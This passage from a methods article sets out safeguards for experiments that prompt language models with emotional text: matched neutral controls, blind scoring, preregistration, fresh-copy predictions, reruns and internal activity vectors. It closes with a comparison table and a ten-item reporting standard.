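If runs of the same story have a correlation of 0.3, five stories would give only 5 / 0.3 ≈ 17 effective observations, even with unlimited runs. If the researchers turn off the randomness in the model's replies, the runs of each story become nearly identical, the correlation approaches 1, and the 1,000 runs count as about five observations. The researchers can still describe precisely how this model responds to these five stories.

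Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends either averaging the runs within each independent unit, here each story, or using a statistical model that accounts for the grouping. Runs are also grouped by language model, and Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five language models as descriptions of those models rather than of language models in general.

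Using every item in every condition makes a comparison more precise. In Joshi and colleagues' large test of emotional wording, differences between questions accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy, but they largely cancelled out because every question appeared in every condition. The precision of such a paired design depends on how much the effect of the wording varies from question to question.

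The stories should also differ in subject. Keeman spread each emotion over six kinds of situation, including inheritance and medical failure. If all the anger stories were about money, a reaction to money could be mistaken for a reaction to anger. Superficial variations are worth testing too. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites research in which trivial changes, such as relabeling the answer options, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time.

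### Blind scoring and preregistration

A rater who knows which participants watched the sad film may read sadness into an ambiguous answer. The same can happen with model replies, whether the rater is a person or another model. Hiding the prompt from the rater isn't always enough, because a reply may mention the ambush described in the prompt or repeat a phrase from the instruction. Usman's automatic word counts had this weakness, since some of the counted words were in the prompts.

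The lumber-company experiment, *The Word 'Upset' Makes Models Act Upset*, is a better example. Besides hiding the names, the experimenter scored each model's messages with a classifier trained only on the other models, so that a model's peculiar style could not influence its own scores. A further check would be to ask raters to guess the condition, because the scoring is not really blind if they do much better than chance.

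Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. It matters even more with models than with people, because another attempt costs almost nothing. Imagine a researcher who tries 12 wordings at three levels of randomness when emotion has no effect. If the 36 tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

Researchers can preregister a study even though prompts usually need some development. Lin suggests first registering a plan for developing and testing the questionnaire or task, then registering the final experiment once that work is complete. Researchers can label later additions as exploratory, as Joshi and colleagues did with their control with irrelevant text, which they had added after seeing the main result.

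Researchers should also decide beforehand when to stop collecting runs. Lin gives the example of stopping once the confidence interval for the average extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. The interval has to account for the grouping of runs, or it will reach that width far too early.

### Asking a fresh copy to predict the answers

Simulator controls test whether people could produce a result from their knowledge alone. To run one on a model, researchers can open a new conversation, describe the procedure, and ask what answers a model would give. The model in that conversation has not been through the induction, so its answers are less affected by earlier exposure than those of a volunteer who has already taken part in similar studies.

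It is hard to decide how much of the procedure to show the fresh copy. Velten's simulators saw too few statements for a fair comparison, so giving the copy the full story seems sensible. But the story is the whole treatment, so a copy that has it in context can't avoid being treated, whereas human simulators only sometimes became sad while pretending. Predicting how a model would answer after reading the story is also almost the same task as answering.

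Researchers should run one version with a short description of the story and another with the full text. If the description alone produces the same scores, they could reflect general knowledge of how people react to ambushes, and the story's details may contribute little. If only the full text produces those scores, the comparison can't show whether they come from knowledge of how people react or from mood induction.

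The pattern of answers is more informative than the average. A fresh copy can easily predict that a frightening story raises anxiety scores, but it would be less likely to predict that plain facts raise social bias about as much as anxious texts do. A result that fresh copies fail to predict is harder to explain as the model reproducing a familiar finding. That explanation is still possible, though, because a model might respond to a cue without being able to predict its response.

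### Cover stories

A cover story is meant to keep volunteers from guessing the hypothesis, but Orne warned that even a clever deception may not fool them. Researchers have even less reason to rely on a cover story with models. Lin points out that researchers can keep human participants unaware of their condition, whereas a model given text without explanation fills in the missing background.

It is better to give the text the same ordinary purpose in every condition. Researchers could ask the model to correct the spelling in the story or in the matched neutral text, and then move on to an unrelated task. This explains why the text is there without asking the model to feel anything. They should try several purposes, because an effect that appears with only one may depend on that framing. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that describing the background in great detail can make those details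 unnaturally prominent, so doing that is not a complete solution.

Hiding the comparison between conditions is easier with models. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which adapts randomised trials to language models, assigns a fresh copy of the model to each condition, so no copy sees more than one scenario. A model that saw two scenarios side by side might infer what the researchers expect and adjust its answers.

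### Questions about the study's purpose

Asking volunteers after a study what they thought it was about works poorly because some conceal what they know. It also fails with models, but for other reasons.

When a model answers a question about the study's purpose at the end of a conversation, it interprets the transcript from scratch. A fresh copy given the same transcript could do the same, so the answer is poor evidence of whether a guess about the purpose influenced the earlier replies. Excluding the runs that mention the hypothesis doesn't leave naive participants, because every run uses the same model with the same knowledge and the remaining runs just happened not to mention it. Social desirability scales similarly fail because copies of one model don't differ in how eager they are to please.

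Asking participants whether they recognised a study's purpose can also suggest the answer. Corneille and Lush recount a 1969 dispute over a 17-item questionnaire that Page used to find out whether participants had recognised an experiment's purpose. Staats objected that the questionnaire practically required them to say that they had. Asking a model whether it realised it was in a study of anxiety gives it an equally strong hint.

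It is more useful to show the complete prompt to fresh copies of the model before the experiment and ask what it seems to test and which answer it seems to invite. This measures how obvious the prompt's purpose is, not what a participant was thinking. A frightening story will usually make the purpose more obvious than its neutral match does, so comparing the two still doesn't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the emotional content. But researchers can compare stories of similar emotional intensity and see whether the more obvious ones have larger effects.

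Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, similarly use models to find flaws in studies intended for people. Their system creates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines the reasoning before each answer. One draft question asked how often people had come across content made with AI. Some simulated participants chose "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise such content, so the question mixed up exposure to it with the ability to recognise it.

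In an emotional-prompting study, the same method could show that a model mistakes a first-person ambush story for the user's own experience. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but it can still be useful here because the researcher only needs to find a plausible misreading.

### Separating the induction from the outcome

With models, researchers can copy the conversation after the induction, then give the mood questionnaire in one copy and the main task in another. Neither measurement affects the other, so researchers don't have to choose between measuring mood before the task and after it.

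Separate copies also prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings roughly followed the formula

rating = constant × amount^ρ

where a ρ of 1 means that ratings rise in proportion to the amount. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, gave ratings under three conditions in a gambling task. When each question was in a separate prompt, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20. It rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models could see their earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the sums together. A tenfold larger gain therefore raised the rating by a factor of about 1.5 in separate prompts and of 7 to 10 in a single list.

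Neither format reveals the model's "true" feelings about money. The result shows that researchers have to use the same format in every condition, and that separate prompts are safer for isolating the effect of an induction. Marks and Vollberg also found that the models' ratings did not reliably explain their choices between gambles and sure payments better than the amounts of money did, so a change in reported feeling is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

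### Deleting the induction text

Researchers can delete a frightening story from a model's context before the outcome task. If they also delete everything written after it, any remaining effect would point to a software fault, such as a memory that carries text between conversations.

If researchers delete only the story, an effect that persists may come from the wording of the model's reply. To separate the two influences, they can swap the replies to the frightening story and the neutral text, so that each text is followed by the reply to the other. Scores that vary with the story suggest that the model is still responding to it, while scores that vary with the reply suggest that the model is continuing in the tone of its own words. The swapped conversations must still make sense, since a distressed answer to a text about bank deposits could itself influence what the model writes next.

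The closest published example concerns personality rather than mood. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), language models played members of a crowd reacting to cues such as an alarm. Self-reported pleasantness was 0.20 to 0.40 points lower for characters described as neurotic than for those described as stable, depending on the cue. Deleting the personality description reduced every difference to less than 0.01, while rewording the prompt changed the pleasantness scores by at most 0.06. The alarm still caused a strong negative response without the personality text, so that text explained the differences between characters but not the negative response itself. The researchers deleted the text before the run, so they did not test whether an effect can persist after its cause is removed.

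### Rerunning the experiment

Researchers can return a model to any point in a conversation, change one sentence and continue, which they cannot do with a human volunteer. Ho and colleagues used part of this advantage in their gambling game by giving each numbered run the same schedule of wins and losses in every condition, so a lucky sequence of cards could not favour one emotion.

However, reruns are rarely exact. Lin notes that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because of small rounding differences and because companies update their models without announcing it. Some leading models no longer let users set the temperature. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5 for all their models, but two of OpenAI's accept only 1.0, and the service they used did not report which value it applied to Kimi K2.5. Researchers have the best chance of an exact rerun with a downloaded model on unchanged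 hardware and software.

An unannounced model update can also look like an effect of emotional prompting if researchers test all the neutral prompts one week and all the emotional ones the next. Alternating the conditions avoids this. Researchers should also check that their software isn't returning stored replies, which would make the model look perfectly consistent.

### Measuring internal activity

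Emotion vectors like those of Sofroniew and colleagues depend on the texts researchers use to build them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that this dependence can be serious for a different concept, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Researchers usually measure a model's recognition that it is being tested by comparing its average activity after prompts that announce a test with its average activity after prompts that do not. The difference is a direction, like an emotion vector. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairings with the same tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the resulting score was 0.94 with one pairing and −0.82 with another. Depending on the wording of the prompts, a researcher could therefore have concluded that larger models recognise tests better or worse.

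Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the comparison would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.54 with unlimited wordings. Noël also found that directions without any information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the test examples differed superficially from the ordinary ones.

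Emotion vectors may be less fragile, since Sofroniew and colleagues averaged across 1,200 stories for each emotion. The same doubt still applies, especially when researchers compare different models. Comparing matched texts within one model is probably safer, because researchers use the same vector to measure both. Researchers should build each vector from several independently written sets of stories, report the result for every set, and include control vectors that carry no emotional information.

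### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it tests or prevents in people | Version for models | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral text | Effects of reading or waiting | The same scene without the emotional events, plus a condition with no text | Works well |
| Placebo or instruction only | Effects of the request alone | The four-condition design | Works well |
| Opposed instructions | Answers that only follow expectations | The story with a request for, or expectation of, calm | Works well if the scale has room |
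| Many stimuli | Results peculiar to one film or text | Many stories, few runs of each | Essential |
| Blind scoring | Raters' expectations | Remove clues to the condition from replies | Works well |
| Preregistration | Choosing favourable results | Also fix the prompts, models and stopping rule | Essential |
| Simulator control | Results that knowledge alone could produce | A fresh copy predicts the answers | Needs changing; the full story is also the treatment |
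| Cover story | Guessing the hypothesis | An ordinary purpose, identical in all conditions | Needs changing; cannot ensure ignorance |
| Separating induction and outcome | One measurement affecting another | Separate copies for each measurement | Needs changing, then works better than in people |
| Questions about purpose | Awareness of the hypothesis | Ask fresh copies beforehand how obvious the prompt is | Needs changing |
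| Excluding participants who guess | Answers from people who know the hypothesis | None | Fails; all copies have the same knowledge |
| Social desirability scale | Answers from people who want to look good | None | Fails for copies of one model |
| Deleting the induction text | Not possible | Delete the story, or exchange the replies | Shows which text matters |
| Rerunning the same conversation | Not possible | Change one sentence and repeat | Useful, but seldom exact |
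| Measuring internal activity | Bodily measures are a rough equivalent | Vectors from several sets of texts, with control vectors | Useful, but depends on the texts |

### A minimum standard for reporting

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) already gives researchers a reporting standard, with 14 items that apply both to studies of models and to studies that use models as tools. Experts voted on the items in two rounds, 68 in the first and 80 in the second, and the checklist includes those that more than two-thirds supported.

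The checklist covers the exact model, its settings, the prompts, how people checked the output, the code and any competing interests. It only requires disclosure, so a study can meet it without a neutral condition. Comparisons with other models and the risk that a model saw the test during training are optional. Lin fills some of the gaps by asking researchers to report how their data are grouped, when they stopped collecting data and how many comparisons they made.

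Completing the checklist is realistic for a small team. Marks and Vollberg did so for a study whose model access cost about $70. In their answers, they also disclose weaknesses that readers might otherwise miss, such as having only one person check the replies by hand.

A minimum standard for studies of emotional prompting can combine this guidance with the requirements specific to mood induction:

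1. State whether the claim concerns what the model reports, how it behaves or what it feels. Describe the result in terms of the measure, such as "higher anxiety scores after the story".
2. Give the exact model version, provider, dates, method of access and settings, and say whether the system could remember earlier conversations.
3. Publish every prompt in full, including the system prompt. Say whose emotion the text expresses and which text was still in the context at each measurement.
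4. Report the average for every condition, including neutral text and instruction only, as well as the differences between them.
5. Report the number of separate stories, the runs per story, the within-story correlation and the unit of analysis.
6. Report what fresh copies predicted and what they thought the prompt was testing.
7. Say who or what scored the replies, what the scorer could see, and how well the scores agreed with independent human ratings.
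8. Link to the preregistration, and list every prompt, model and outcome tried, including those abandoned.
9. For internal measurements, give the texts behind each vector and the results for alternative wordings and control vectors.
10. Share the code and raw replies, explain any exclusions, and disclose funding and ties to AI companies.
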